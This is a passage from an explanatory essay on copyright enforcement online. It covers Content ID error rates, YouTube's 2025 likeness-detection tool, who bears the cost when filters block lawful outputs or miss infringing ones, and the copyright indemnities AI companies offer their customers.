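Independent reviewers could measure the error rate directly by checking a random sample of Content ID claims. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield did this for a different system in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They sampled from more than 108 million automated removal requests, nearly all to Google's web search. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work in the complaint, and more than a quarter raised questions about their validity. To estimate the misses, YouTube could upload altered copies of registered works and count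 how many Content ID failed to find.

### Likeness detection

In October 2025, YouTube began offering a similar search for faces to creators in its program for sharing advertising revenue. A creator submits a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube then shows the creator a list of videos in which that face may have been generated or altered. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, and YouTube decides whether its privacy rules require removal, considering factors such as whether the video is a parody.

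This system avoids some of the difficulties of an automatic block. The software only has to suggest candidates, and YouTube warned users that the list might include genuine clips of them. A false match takes the creator a few seconds to dismiss, whereas an automatic block would have blocked somebody else's video. But the creator judges the match first, and may sincerely mistake a lookalike for a copy. The lookalike, who may not have enrolled, enters the process only if the creator complains.

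The system puts the burden of joining on the people it protects. To find out whether someone has misused their face, they have to give YouTube identity documents and images of their face, then keep checking the results. At launch, the tool covered only faces, so it would not have helped David Greene.

### Who pays for mistakes

Each method makes someone else pay for its errors.

| Method | A lawful output gets blocked | An infringing output gets through |
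|---|---|---|
| Filtering by the company | The user loses it and usually has no appeal | The owner suffers the harm, often without knowing |
| Removal after notice | The uploader loses it until a dispute succeeds | The owner has to find it and complain each time |
| Liability | The user, if the company filters heavily to avoid lawsuits | The company pays, if the owner can afford to sue |
| Indemnity | The user, if the contract requires strict filters | The company pays for customers whom the contract covers |

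When a filter blocks lawful outputs, the people affected are scattered and each loses little. A parent who can't get Dracula on a party invitation will try another website, while a film studio that finds its character on the first website will call a lawyer. A company that listens to complaints will therefore hear much more about the infringements it missed than about the lawful pictures it blocked.

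Liability makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a company earns four cents from a picture. In the United States, statutory damages for infringing a registered work normally start at $750. If the company expected to pay that for every infringement, it would refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 19,000 chance of infringing ($0.04 ÷ $750). The picture's value to the user affects this calculation only through the four cents.

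Companies don't behave this strictly, partly because most infringements never lead to a payment. If only one in a thousand did, the service would tolerate a risk of about 5% per picture. Courts also award statutory damages per work, not per copy, so the ten-thousandth picture of the same character adds little to what the company already owes. A famous character's owner who has good lawyers can still push a service to be stricter, while the service stays fairly lenient about pictures resembling the illustrator's fox.

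Some AI companies indemnify their customers against copyright claims. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot services against claims over the outputs and to pay any resulting damages, provided the customers leave the built-in filters on and don't try to infringe. OpenAI and Google have made similar promises for some of their paid products. This arrangement makes sense because Microsoft can inspect its own model and filters much more easily than a small business can.

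The filter condition gives customers a reason to accept more false matches than they otherwise would. A design studio that wants to draw its own vampire might prefer a looser filter, but it could lose its protection by using one. The illustrator also benefits, because a large company now backs the small one that printed her fox. But she still has to discover the picture and prove her case against a much better-funded defendant.
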